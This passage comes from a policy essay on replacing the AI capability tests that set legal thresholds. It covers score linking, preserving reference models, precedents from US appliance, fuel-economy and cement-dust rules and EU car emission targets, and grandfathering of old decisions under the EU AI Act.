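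The drop in scores on the remade ImageNet test suggests that writing a new test as similar as possible to the old one, without anchors, would not let a regulator compare scores accurately enough for a legal threshold.

### Keeping reference models

Anchor models avoid some of these problems, but companies withdraw old models. METR had results for 33 models on its old tasks and retested only 14 of them on the new ones. Some of the others were no longer available to the public. Very old models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR left out others because they were far behind the frontier when they came out. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but only with the old software.

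For research on trends, METR could fill the gap by using the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 alongside new results for later models. A regulator couldn't convert a threshold this way, because conversion requires results from the same models on both versions.

The problem is worse when a reference model defines the threshold, as GPT-4o does in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues. As long as the model is available, a regulator can run it on the new test and use its score as the new threshold. Once the developer has withdrawn that exact version, the regulator has to estimate the threshold from other models' scores on both tests, and the estimate will include any errors in the conversion.

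A law that depends on reference models should therefore require that they be preserved. The regulator needs the weights or guaranteed access to the exact version, along with the settings, tools and software used in the original test. It also needs the raw answers so that it can mark them again after a correction. Developers may object to handing over their weights, and a store of several companies' models would attract thieves. It would be less risky to let each developer keep its own model, with a legal duty to run it for the regulator on request. A published hash of the weights would show whether the file had changed. Models with freely downloadable weights are easier to preserve because anybody can keep a copy, and any that are close enough to the threshold can serve as anchors.

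The regulator wouldn't need many reference models. In the worked example, where new scores typically missed the line by 0.3, about a dozen centred on the threshold would give a 95% margin of roughly 0.2. With a fixed threshold, the regulator could keep using the same dozen for as long as it could run them, and they would become less commercially sensitive as the frontier advanced. With a relative threshold, it would need new reference models every time the frontier moved, so it would have to preserve each generation before the developer retired it.

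## How have other regulators replaced a test without changing the standard?

Linking can show where an old threshold falls on a new scale, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to move the threshold there. Regulators of factories, household appliances and cars also enforce limits that depend on a test, and they have dealt with this problem for decades. American appliance law requires the regulator to move the limit when the test changes. American fuel-economy law ties the test for cars to the one used in 1975, and the EU gave each car manufacturer its own converted target.

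### Two ways to measure dust from a cement plant

In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed in. The amount of dust an inspector finds depends on the equipment. EPA had first proposed to count what collected in a probe, a dry filter and a set of impingers, which are bottles of liquid that catch material the filter misses. It dropped the impingers in the final rule, *Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources* (1971). EPA said it had adjusted the limits where appropriate and that they still required the same degree of control.

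Cement manufacturers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court's opinion, by Leventhal (1973), in *Portland Cement Association v. William D. Ruckelshaus*, includes results from an Oregon plant under both methods:

| Run | With impingers (lb per ton) | Without impingers (lb per ton) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.261 |
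| Average | 0.396 | 0.272 |

Under the final rule, compliance depended on the average of three runs, so the plant would have failed with the impingers and passed without them, although its emissions were the same. The method without impingers measured 46% as much dust as the other in one run and 90% as much in another, so no single conversion factor fits the results.

EPA seems never to have adjusted the limit for cement. A commenter on the original proposal already quoted it as 0.30 pounds. Between the proposal and the final rule, the limit fell from 0.12 to 0.10 grains per cubic foot of gas for power plants and from 0.10 to 0.08 for incinerators, but stayed at 0.03 for cement. If the cement limit did not change, EPA made it easier to meet by counting less of the dust.

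The court was more concerned about another mismatch, between the tests EPA used to set the limits and those it required for compliance. The Clean Air Act required limits that new plants could achieve, and EPA relied on tests at existing plants to show that its limits were achievable. At a plant in Pennsylvania, its contractor had sampled for no more than 30 minutes at a time, but the rule used two-hour averages. The contractor had also noted that the plant was holding back production, although the rule required compliance tests at the maximum rate. Leventhal wrote that a significant difference between the methods used to set and enforce a standard "raises serious questions about the validity of the standard".

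The court told EPA to explain the differences and answer the manufacturers' criticisms, without striking down the standard. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975), the court upheld the standards two years later because EPA's response was adequate. So the case supports a duty to explain a mismatch, which is weaker than a duty to convert the limit.

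An AI law could easily create a mismatch of this kind. If legislators set a threshold after seeing scores from ten attempts per task and the regulator then allows only one attempt, a model could score below the threshold and be exempt from duties that legislators meant to apply to it.

The frequency of measurement can matter too. ELR's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000) reports that the same court set aside EPA guidance on periodic monitoring because the guidance broadened a 1992 rule. A plant that sometimes exceeds its limit is more likely to be caught if it has to measure every week instead of every year.

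The cement case also dealt with a quick visual test. EPA had limited the opacity of a plant's smoke to 10%, as judged by trained observers. In an earlier government trial, six trained inspectors had all rated a plume with 0% opacity above 0%, and three had rated it above 20%. Leventhal distinguished between using such a test to spot possible violations and making it the standard itself, and asked EPA to show that observers could judge 10% with reasonable accuracy. The same distinction applies to the AI test proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Its first step looks like a screening test, but the result is final for any model that fails.

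### Moving the limit with the test

US appliance law goes further than the cement case and requires a conversion. Under the U.S. Code's *Test procedures* section, the Secretary of Energy must review the test for each type of product at least every seven years. Before changing a test, the Secretary must work out whether the new version would alter the measured energy or water use of any product. If it would, the Secretary must take these steps as part of the same rulemaking:

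1. Choose a representative sample of products that only just comply with the existing standard.
2. Measure them with the new test.
3. Make the average result the new standard.

For example, suppose the law lets refrigerators of a certain size use up to 400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The new test opens the door more often, so it gives higher readings. The regulator finds five models that just comply:

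| Model | Old test (kWh) | New test (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 430 |
| B | 400 | 442 |
| C | 399 | 436 |
| D | 398 | 451 |
| E | 398 | 441 |

The average on the new test is 440 kWh, which becomes the new limit. A refrigerator that went from 360 kWh on the old test to 400 on the new one passes both times, and one that went from 420 to 462 fails both times. If the regulator had kept the limit at 400, all five models in the table would have become illegal.

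Models B, D and E met the old limit but are above 440. This is normal, since about half of a sample usually falls above its average. The statute treats existing models as compliant, but a new design with the same readings as model D would fail.

When the Department of Energy (2019) proposed a new way of counting the energy used by automatic icemakers in refrigerators, it wanted to adjust the standards so that manufacturers would not have to improve products that already complied and products that had failed would not start to pass. It adjusted them in the final rule (Department of Energy, 2021).

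A single limit can achieve both aims only if every product that passed the old test does better on the new one than every product that failed. This holds if the new test adds the same amount to every reading, but not if a refrigerator that passed goes from 398 to 451 kWh and one that failed goes from 410 to 438. Any limit that lets the first pass will also let the second pass, so the regulator has to decide whether it is worse to fail the first or pass the second.

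Converting a standard to a new test can take years. The Department of Energy's *Energy conservation program for consumer products and certain commercial and industrial equipment* (2014) introduced a water-heater test with a new pattern of hot-water use and a new outlet temperature. The test's mandatory date depended partly on when the department published a conversion factor. The department published the factors almost two and a half years after the test, in a final rule titled *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products and Certain Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2016). The rule converted manufacturers' old test results as well as the legal standards.

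A regulator can avoid converting the old limit to a new test by changing the standard and the test together. The Department of Energy (2010) adopted a new refrigerator test but did not require manufacturers to use it until new standards were ready. This works if the regulator was going to reconsider the limit anyway, but an AI regulator whose test questions have leaked can't wait several years for a new standard before replacing them.

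Congress has considered the opposite risk, that a new standard might be issued before its test is finished. A House of Representatives report (2026) describes a bill that would stop the department from issuing a new standard for a product until it had published any new or amended test the product needed. The same rule would suit AI, since a capability threshold means little without a protocol for measuring it.

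### Are there enough AI models near the threshold?

The appliance method needs many products that just meet the limit. These exist because extra efficiency costs money, so many manufacturers design to the legal minimum. There are fewer AI models, and their scores are more spread out. Among the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested, a regulator might have found two or three that only just passed.

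An average over so few models would be unreliable. If models with the same score on the old test typically differ by 4 points on the new one, the average of three models has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for twelve.

Having few models also biases the result, because the regulator has to include some that passed comfortably. Suppose the old threshold is 70% and the three lowest-scoring models above it have 71%, 74% and 78%. Their average is more than 4 points above the threshold, so using their average on the new test would set the new threshold too high. Linking avoids this by using models on both sides of the threshold and estimating where the old threshold falls between them. An AI law would therefore do better to copy the appliance law's duty to convert but use a linking method for the calculation.

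Random error adds a smaller bias. A score near 70% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. If most models are weaker than the threshold, chance will have raised the scores of more of the models at exactly 70% than it lowered. Those models will tend to do slightly worse on any new test, so the converted threshold will be too low. To prevent this, the regulator can select models by their scores on one set of old questions, then measure them again on a second set of the same kind.

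A regulator could also get more models near the threshold by requiring providers to keep several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Earlier checkpoints are usually weaker, so the regulator could run both versions of the test on models with a range of abilities. But checkpoints from one training run probably share the same strengths and weaknesses, so the regulator would learn less from ten of them than from ten separate models. An early checkpoint may also fail questions it could otherwise answer because it can't yet follow instructions.

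The appliance method also depends on the sample being available. A laboratory can keep an old refrigerator in storage, but for AI, a legal duty to preserve models would have to be in force before the regulator decided to change the test.

### Keeping the 1975 car test

US law keeps the old fuel economy test for passenger cars. The U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* section requires EPA to use the procedures it used for model year 1975, "or procedures that give comparable results". Those procedures weight an urban driving cycle at 55% and a highway cycle at 45%. EPA must announce any substantive change at least 12 months before the model year it applies to.

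The combined figure comes from the fuel used per mile. If a car gets C miles per gallon (mpg) in the city test and H in the highway test, its result is

F = 1 / (0.55/C + 0.45/H).

A car that gets 30 mpg in the city test and 40 in the highway test has a combined figure of 33.8 mpg.

Because of this rule, a 30 mpg requirement means about the same laboratory performance today as it did decades ago. EPA can't loosen or tighten the requirement by choosing a different driving cycle, and legislators can compare cars across many years.

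The words "comparable results" still allow some changes. According to *Air Programs*, a reproduction of federal regulations, tests for compliance with carbon-dioxide standards generally still combine the city and highway cycles. But from model year 2027, manufacturers must use petrol with 10% ethanol in new tests that determine fuel economy. A gallon of this fuel contains less energy than a gallon without ethanol, so a car travels less far on it. EPA has to adjust the calculation for this difference to keep results comparable.

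The old compliance test gives results that differ from what drivers get on the road. The statute doesn't apply the 1975 rule to the fuel-economy labels on new cars, so EPA could update those separately. In *Motor vehicles; fuel economy labeling*, a proposal for labels from model year 2008, EPA expected more realistic methods to lower the city figure by 10% to 20% and the highway figure by 5% to 15% for most vehicles. The proposal did not change the compliance test.

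At the middle of each range, the example car would get 25.5 mpg in the city and 36 on the highway. The same formula then gives 29.4 mpg instead of 33.8, so the car would use about 15% more fuel per mile than its legal figure implies. The label is also an estimate, and drivers may get higher or lower mileage.

Such a gap is tolerable if it stays roughly constant, since legislators can ask for a higher laboratory figure. It becomes a problem if manufacturers learn to improve the test result without reducing fuel use on the road. The legal figure would then keep rising while drivers saved little fuel.

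### Would a frozen AI test still measure anything?

An AI test that never changed would lose its value faster than the 1975 car test. Manufacturers can tune a car to a published driving cycle, but its engine still has to burn fuel to complete it. A model that has memorised published answers may not need the capability the test is supposed to measure.

Saturation alone would not be a good reason to abandon a test with a fixed threshold, so the regulator mainly needs to replace leaked questions. The "comparable results" wording would allow new questions as long as they were equally difficult. A hidden pool of questions, split at random into several sets, could supply them for years.

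It is less clear what to do about the tools and computing time a model gets during the test. An output limit that was generous in 2024 could make later models look weak, as one did with DeepSeek-R1 in the trial of 33 models. A frozen trigger test could then exempt a very capable model just because the regulator's software was out of date.

But updating the tools can also change the standard. Suppose a model scores 62% with the tools available when the law was passed and 73% with those available three years later. If the threshold is 70%, the law's duties begin to apply to the model even though its weights haven't changed. Legislators may have wanted this, since people who misuse a model will use the newest tools. If so, the law should say that the standard covers what people can do with the model using current tools, because a standard for the model alone would require fixed tools.

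As with the two fuel-economy figures, the regulator could compromise by keeping one comparable test for legal decisions and publishing a second score from up-to-date tasks and tools. The second score would have no legal effect, but a growing gap between the two would be a sign to legislators that the legal test no longer reflected what models could do.

### Converting each manufacturer's target

The EU replaced its car emissions test and converted its targets to match. From 2017 it moved from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) to a more demanding laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Cars generally emit more carbon dioxide per kilometre on the new test. The 2020 targets still used the old test, so the EU needed results on both scales during the changeover.

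Under the correlation procedure, manufacturers tested a new car on the WLTP, and a computer simulation estimated what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. If the estimate was too far from the NEDC figure the manufacturer had declared, a laboratory could run the old test on the actual car.

Regulation (EU) 2019/631 then converted the target separately for each manufacturer:

new target = W × (T / N)

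A manufacturer's new target is W × T/N, where W is the average emissions of its new cars in 2020 on the new test, the WLTP, N is their average on the old test, the NEDC, and T is its 2020 NEDC target. Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 95 grams per kilometre, and its cars average 100 grams on the NEDC and 120 on the WLTP. Its new target is 120 × 95/100, or 114 grams. Another manufacturer with the same NEDC figures but a WLTP average of 125 grams gets a target of 118.75. Both have to cut emissions by 5%, as they did before the change.

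The conversion used figures from the manufacturers, and the European Commission found that manufacturers had an incentive to inflate them. Manufacturers normally want low emissions on the WLTP, but high results in the starting years could make their later targets easier to meet, because the EU had defined those targets as percentage cuts from a baseline. A 15% cut from 120 grams gives a target of 102 grams. If a manufacturer declares 126 grams for the same cars, the target rises to 107.1 grams.

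Manufacturers could do this because the rules allowed them to declare a higher figure than they had measured. The EU fixed this by requiring them to report the measured values as well, and using those values in the baseline for the 2025 and 2030 targets. The Commission also clarified the test conditions, since a manufacturer could inflate a measured value by running the test badly.

### Could AI providers distort the overlap?

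An AI regulator needs a similar overlap period, in which the same models take both versions of the test. On a trigger test, providers would want the converted threshold to be as high as possible.

Suppose the old threshold is 70%. A provider's existing model scores exactly 70% on the old version and would score 60% on the new one under the same conditions. The provider gives it extra attempts and better tools on the new version, and it scores 66%. If the regulator uses this model to convert the threshold, it will set the new one at 66%. The provider's next model scores 64% under normal conditions and escapes the duties, although the threshold should have been 60%. The provider could also raise the converted threshold by running its existing model badly on the old version.

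The regulator can reduce this risk by running both versions itself under one protocol. It should use models that providers released before they knew about the change, and keep the raw answers. With twelve models in the sample, a false gain of 6 points for one would raise the average by only half a point. The regulator could also leave out a provider's own models when calculating that provider's threshold. But this would not help if several providers inflated their results, since they would all benefit from a higher threshold.

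In the cement case, EPA allowed alternative test methods but required whoever proposed one to provide evidence that it was equivalent to the official method. The regulator could apply the same rule to an AI provider that wants to use its own testing software. The provider would have to test a range of models, including some near the threshold, with both its own software and the official software. Equal average scores would not be enough if the provider's software gave lower scores to the strongest models.

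The EU's separate targets for each manufacturer would not suit a capability threshold. The car rules required each manufacturer to improve its fleet, so it made sense to account for its starting point. A capability threshold is meant to identify models that can do certain things. If each provider had its own conversion, the providers of two equally capable models could have different duties because the new test had changed their older models' scores by different amounts.

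### Does a relative standard avoid the problem?

The EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it needs no conversion when a new version of a test differs only in difficulty. The regulator can run the provider's model and the leading models on the new version and see whether the provider's model matches or exceeds them. If the new questions are harder, every score falls and the comparison is still fair. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, which would need converting even if only the difficulty changed.

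Changing the mix of skills in a test can change which models are regulated. Suppose the leading model solves 90% of software tasks and 70% of science questions, while a provider's model solves 80% of each. On a test that weights the two equally, both models score 80%. On a new version with 70% of the weight on software, the leader scores 84% and the provider's model still scores 80%. The provider's model now trails the leader and may fall outside the regulated class, even though neither model has changed. The regulator would therefore have to keep the mix of skills fixed or justify the new one.

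The regulator also needs current access to the leading models. If a developer has withdrawn a model, the regulator has only its score on the old version of the test and must still link scores between the two versions.

Even switching to a better test can change which models are regulated. In the earlier example of a nearly saturated benchmark, the leader scored 96% and another model 93%, a gap that was not statistically significant. If "match" means not reliably lower, the second model is regulated. On a harder version with the same mix of skills, the leader might score 60% and the second model 40%. That gap is clear, so the second model would no longer be regulated, only because the new test is more precise. The regulator could avoid this by defining "match" as being within a fixed distance of the leader, such as half a point on the ability scale, but it would then have to link the two versions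 to find out how large half a point is on the new one.

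## What happens to decisions made under the old test?

Suppose a model scores 68% on version 1 of a trigger test with a threshold of 70%, so its provider has no duties. A year later, the questions have leaked and the regulator replaces the test. The old threshold converts to 60% on version 2, and the model scores 63%. The model is now above the threshold, even though nobody has changed the model and the regulator converted the threshold as well as it could. The law has to specify whether the provider can still rely on the old result.

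Leaving an old decision in force after the rule or test behind it has changed is known as grandfathering. A law could choose among four rules:

- The old decision stands for good.
- It stands until the product changes.
- It stands until a fixed date.
- It lapses as soon as the new test takes effect.

Existing laws and certification schemes contain examples of all four.

### Decisions that stand for good

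The American appliance law, which requires the regulator to convert a limit when a new test changes the readings, also protects products that already complied. Under the U.S. Code, an appliance model that was in use before the converted limit took effect, and met the old limit the day before, counts as meeting the new one, as does any later revision with the same energy or water use. The protection has no end date. In the earlier refrigerator example, model D used 398 kWh on the old test and 451 on the new one, above the new limit of 440. Its manufacturer could keep selling it, and could redesign the shelves if the energy use stayed the same.

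The clause belongs to the provisions on changing a test, so it seems to protect a product only from the effects of a new test. If the Secretary of Energy later set a stricter standard in the ordinary way, model D would probably have to meet it. The manufacturer will also have to change the advertised figure from 398 kWh to 451 kWh. Starting 180 days after a new test is in place, any energy figure on a label or in a broadcast advertisement must come from that test, though the Secretary can allow up to 180 more days in cases of hardship.

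An AI law could copy this by letting a provider keep its old status but requiring it to publish the model's score on the current test version. That would require one extra test run and let legislators see how many exempt models were now above the threshold.

### Decisions that stand until the product changes

The EU AI Act applies this rule to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which are a separate category from general-purpose models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

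The amendments made the protected group larger by moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. For recruitment software, that date is 2 December 2027. A company that releases such software in October 2027 would have had to comply under the original text. Now it does not have to comply until it significantly changes the design.

This rule gives a company a reason to leave its product unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer. A law can reduce the problem by listing changes that don't count, such as security fixes. The Act's definition of a "substantial modification" similarly excludes changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

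### Decisions that stand until a fixed date

The US and Canadian governments rely on tested cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data. In 2019 a new American standard, FIPS 140-3, replaced FIPS 140-2. According to *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, testing under the new standard began in September 2020. The old certificates could stay active for five years or until 21 September 2026, when NIST would move the remaining ones to a "historical list". (The schedule on the same page gives 22 September.) *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on 21 September that the move was taking place that day.

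NIST still supports buying and using modules with historical certificates for existing systems. An AI regulator could do the same with clearance tests. When a model's clearance expired, the provider could continue to serve its current customers but could not sign up new ones until the model passed the new version of the test. This would be practical for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but hardly possible for one that anybody can download.

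A fixed date works only if companies can get a new decision before it arrives. NIST warned buyers that they might have few FIPS 140-3 modules to choose from for several years. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes a related problem with encryption designed to resist quantum computers. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two such methods in April 2025, but the certificate for the validated version came about 19 months later. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 validation records Hurst collected covered either method. A company that had to switch by a certain date could find no suitable certified product.

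An AI regulator could create the same queue by letting every old decision expire on one day. If 40 models need retests and the regulator can run two a month, the last provider will wait 20 months. Basing each expiry date on the model's test date would spread out the work. The regulator could also extend a decision automatically if it caused the delay.

#### The AI Act's extra two years

Article 111(3) of the AI Act also gives providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments changed several other deadlines but kept this one. The European Commission gave the same date before the amendments, and it appears in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

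A provider that released its model on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years to comply than a competitor that released an equally capable one the next day. The Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a provider might argue that a version released in 2026 gets the same extra time as its 2025 predecessor. Article 111(3) refers only to "models", not to later versions.

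Article 111 uses a date to phase in duties, but the Act has no matching rule for a change of test. If the Commission adopted a capability test and later replaced it, Article 111 would not determine how long a result from the first version remained valid.

### Decisions that lapse at once

The AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, apply to every AI system, regardless of when it came onto the market. Companies still had some warning, because the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which applied from 2 December, a little over four months later.

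Certification schemes can be quicker. A NIST table lists what happened to existing certificates when the agency stopped accepting particular encryption methods. For modules that created keys or signatures with an old version of the RSA method, NIST took the last submissions on 31 August 2020 and moved the certificates to the historical list the next day. Certificates for several older ways of agreeing on a shared key lasted 18 months after the last submissions. For some other methods, NIST stopped accepting new submissions but left existing certificates alone.

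NIST used different rules within the same scheme. An AI regulator could also choose its rule according to why it is replacing a test. If a provider passed a clearance test because the answers had leaked, the regulator has lost its evidence that the model is safe, and the clearance should lapse at once. If the regulator has only found a cheaper way to measure the same thing, it has no reason to end existing clearances quickly.

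### When has a model changed?

A decision that stands until the product changes needs a definition of change, which is hard to write for AI models because developers update them constantly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, finds no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It therefore proposes ways to measure how far the model's behaviour has changed and leaves the threshold to policymakers. Like the Centre's study of high-impact capabilities, the paper gives the opinion of outside experts and is not Commission policy.

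The researchers prefer to compare capability profiles. Each model gets a level in four broad areas of ability. If O₁ to O₄ are the original model's levels and A₁ to A₄ those of the altered one, the distance between them is

d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|.

They chose a plain sum because it adds up correctly over a series of updates, as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose a provider updates its model twice:

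| Version | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| First update | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Second update | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Suppose two updates each change a model by 1.0, for a total of 2.0, and the law counts a model as new at 1.5. Neither update is enough alone, but the final model is new. A regulator therefore has to compare each updated model with the version it tested. Otherwise a provider could change a model substantially through small updates without triggering the rule. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) similarly advises companies that adapt other developers' models to track all their changes, because small ones may add up to a new model.

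The distance has two weaknesses for a capability threshold. It treats losses like gains, so a model that a developer shrank to save money could count as new because it got worse. Adding up only the gains would make more sense for a trigger test. The profile also measures broad ability, so intensive training on hacking might hardly change a model's levels in the four areas. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the profile is unsuitable for laws concerned with a few specific tasks.

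For narrow changes they suggest comparing the two models' answers to each question. The measure they discuss, called CAPA, corrects the agreement between models for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose both models get 80% right on questions with four options and give the same answer to 90% of them. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 65.3% of questions, because both would be right on 64% and pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. Adjusted for this expected agreement, the models' similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71, where 1 would be complete agreement, so they are measurably different despite having the same score.

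Neither measure shows whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. Only rerunning the trigger test can show that, so the regulator should use a measure of change to decide when to retest, and base the model's status on the retest result.

#### Compute as a sign of change

Measuring a model's behaviour after every update takes work. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider easier ways to detect change, such as tracking the money, data or computing power used for the update. They conclude that researchers would first have to test how well each of these measures predicts a change in behaviour, separately for each method of altering a model. For example, some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small part of the model and need much less computing power than others.

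The Commission already uses such a shortcut for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the main criterion for becoming the provider of the modified model is a significant change in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a company meets this criterion if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25.

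A third is a great deal of computing power, and much less training could teach a model a dangerous skill. The rule also depends on who does the training. If the original provider fine-tunes its model, the Commission still sees one model, but an outside company that did the same training with enough compute would become the provider of a modified one. This would be a poor way to decide whether an old test result still describes the model, though it may be a sensible way to assign duties to companies.

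### The four rules in three cases

| Rule | Exempt on version 1, above the threshold on version 2 | Regulated, then below a raised threshold | Same weights, more able with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for good | Never gets the duties | Keeps the duties for ever | Stays exempt |
| Until the product changes | Exempt until the next major update | Regulated until the next major update | Stays exempt if only the weights count |
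| Until a fixed date | Exempt until the date | Regulated until the date | Exempt until a retest at the date |
| Lapses at once | Gets the duties with version 2 | Loses the duties with the new threshold | Stays exempt until the regulator adopts a new version |

#### Above the threshold on the new version

Letting an old exemption lapse at once makes a provider's status depend heavily on chance, even if it sounds safest for the model in the opening example. Suppose a model's true score is 69%, the threshold is 70%, and every test version has a standard error of 3 points. The model will reach 70% on about 37% of versions. If the regulator brings in a new version every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, and the errors are independent, the model has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold at least once in five versions. It may score below the threshold again six months later.

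The law could prevent this by changing a model's status only when its new score is clearly on the other side of the threshold. If the model had to reach 76% to lose its exemption, the chance of this happening by luck in five versions would be about 5%. But the regulator would then miss some models that ought to have duties. A model with a true score of 74% would have only a one-in-four chance of reaching 76% on each version. This margin should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, when the regulator would test the model on enough questions to establish which side of the threshold it is on.

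In the opening example, the model's 63% is only one standard error above the converted threshold of 60%. The model would keep its exemption for now.

#### Below a raised threshold

If a model is already subject to duties, the effect of a higher threshold should depend on why it was raised. If the new number only converts the old standard to a harder or easier test, a model that falls below it has probably done so because of measurement error, so the same buffer should apply. If legislators raised a fixed threshold because they decided that the old level of capability was harmless, the duties have lost their purpose and can end at once.

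A threshold set relative to a reference model is the difficult case. In the trial of 33 models, switching to the newer reference model would have freed seven of the nine regulated models from regulation. Their providers would no longer have had to protect them against theft or report serious incidents, although the models were as capable as before. By then, however, someone who wanted to misuse AI would have had better models to choose from, so the older ones would have added less to the risk.

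A rule that lets decisions stand until the product changes works especially badly here. Providers of exempt models have a reason to avoid updates, while providers of regulated models have a reason to make a change large enough to trigger a new assessment under the higher threshold.

Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. The designation stays in force in the meantime. The amended text keeps these conditions.

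A new leading model would probably qualify as a new reason, because it changes what counts as "the most advanced". A new test version is less certain to qualify. If version 2 shows that version 1 overrated the designated model from the start, the Commission could say that only the evidence is new and that no reason has arisen since the designation. A law whose tests are expected to change should state that a significantly lower score on a new version is enough to justify a request.

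A model might keep its designation even with a much lower score, because the Commission reassesses it against all the criteria in Annex XIII, including its number of users. Article 52(5) also covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A provider whose model entered the category through the compute presumption can contest this with its notification, but the article gives it no similar right to request a reassessment six months later.

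#### New tools, same weights

If a decision stands until the product changes, it may never end for a model like the one in the earlier example. Better tools alone raised that model's score from 62% to 73%, past the threshold of 70%. Pacchiardi and colleagues list prompting, tool use and supporting software among the techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", although these may improve its performance. They treat a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations the same way, because it changes the model's input but not the model itself. Training a model to use tools does count as a change, because it alters the weights.

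That definition of a model is reasonable, but it is a bad one for deciding when a capability result is out of date. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that tool use can be decisive in a designation, because a new tool could justify placing a model in the top category even though the model would count as unchanged under the definition.

Letting decisions lapse when a new test takes effect doesn't solve this either, because the regulator may have no reason to replace the test. If decisions lapse on a fixed date, a retest will eventually detect the change. To detect it sooner, the law could tie the original decision to both the model and the tools the regulator tested it with, and require a retest when the provider releases substantially better tools. The provider can't control tools that outsiders build, so for those it should be enough to let the regulator order a retest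 when it sees a large improvement.

### Reliance and equal treatment

The strongest reason to respect old decisions is that people act on them. A provider may have signed contracts and set prices on the understanding that its model had no duties, and its customers may have built products on the model. If an official decision gave them good grounds to expect that the model would continue to have no duties, they have what lawyers call a legitimate expectation. The expectation is weaker if the decision came with an expiry date or a warning that the test would change. A regulator that expects to replace its test should therefore include an expiry date or such a warning in every decision from the beginning.

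The argument is also weaker for trigger tests than for clearance tests. A provider that loses an exemption has to do more work but can usually keep selling its model meanwhile, whereas one that loses a clearance may have to withdraw the model, and its customers lose it too. Unfortunately, mistakes are also most dangerous in old clearances. A provider whose clearance is expiring through no fault of its own should at least get its retest before the regulator closes the market to it.

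Equal treatment can be an argument for or against grandfathering. If two providers got the same score on version 1, it would be unfair for one to lose its exemption first only because the regulator happened to order its retest first. A common rule for all existing models avoids that. But grandfathering also means that a new model must meet requirements that don't apply to an equally capable older one, which often belongs to a larger, better-established competitor. That advantage is easier to justify for a year than for the life of the product.

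### Continuing risk and rushed releases

The harm a model can do doesn't depend on when it was tested. If version 2 gives good evidence that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, an old score of 68% doesn't reduce the danger. Grandfathering is therefore easier to defend for duties that are mostly paperwork than for duties that prevent severe harm. A law could require incident reporting and protection against theft soon after the new result, and allow more time for documentation.

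Grandfathering also rewards companies for releasing models early. Suppose a regulator announces in January that version 2 will apply from July, and that models already on the market in July will keep their old status permanently. A developer whose model would pass version 1 but fail version 2 gains an advantage by releasing it in June, and may skip some safety testing to meet that date. The EU created this kind of incentive when it published the dates in Article 111, though the two-year limit weakens it for general-purpose models.

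The regulator can remove most of the incentive by protecting only models that were on the market when it announced the change. This would disadvantage a developer that had spent months training a model with version 1 in mind. The law could make an exception for models whose final training run had begun before the announcement, which the developer could prove with its computing records. The developer would still want to release its model soon, but it would keep the protection even if it missed the July date.

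### New duties and penalties for the past

A duty based on a new test is retroactive only if it covers what a provider did before the test took effect, although providers may object to any such duty as retroactive. Suppose version 2 takes effect in July and shows that a model released in January is above the threshold. A duty to report serious incidents from July onwards applies to an old model but covers only what the provider does next. A fine for failing to report an incident in March would punish the provider for not doing something it had no duty to do at the time. Legal systems generally reject such punishment, and an AI law should rule it out explicitly.

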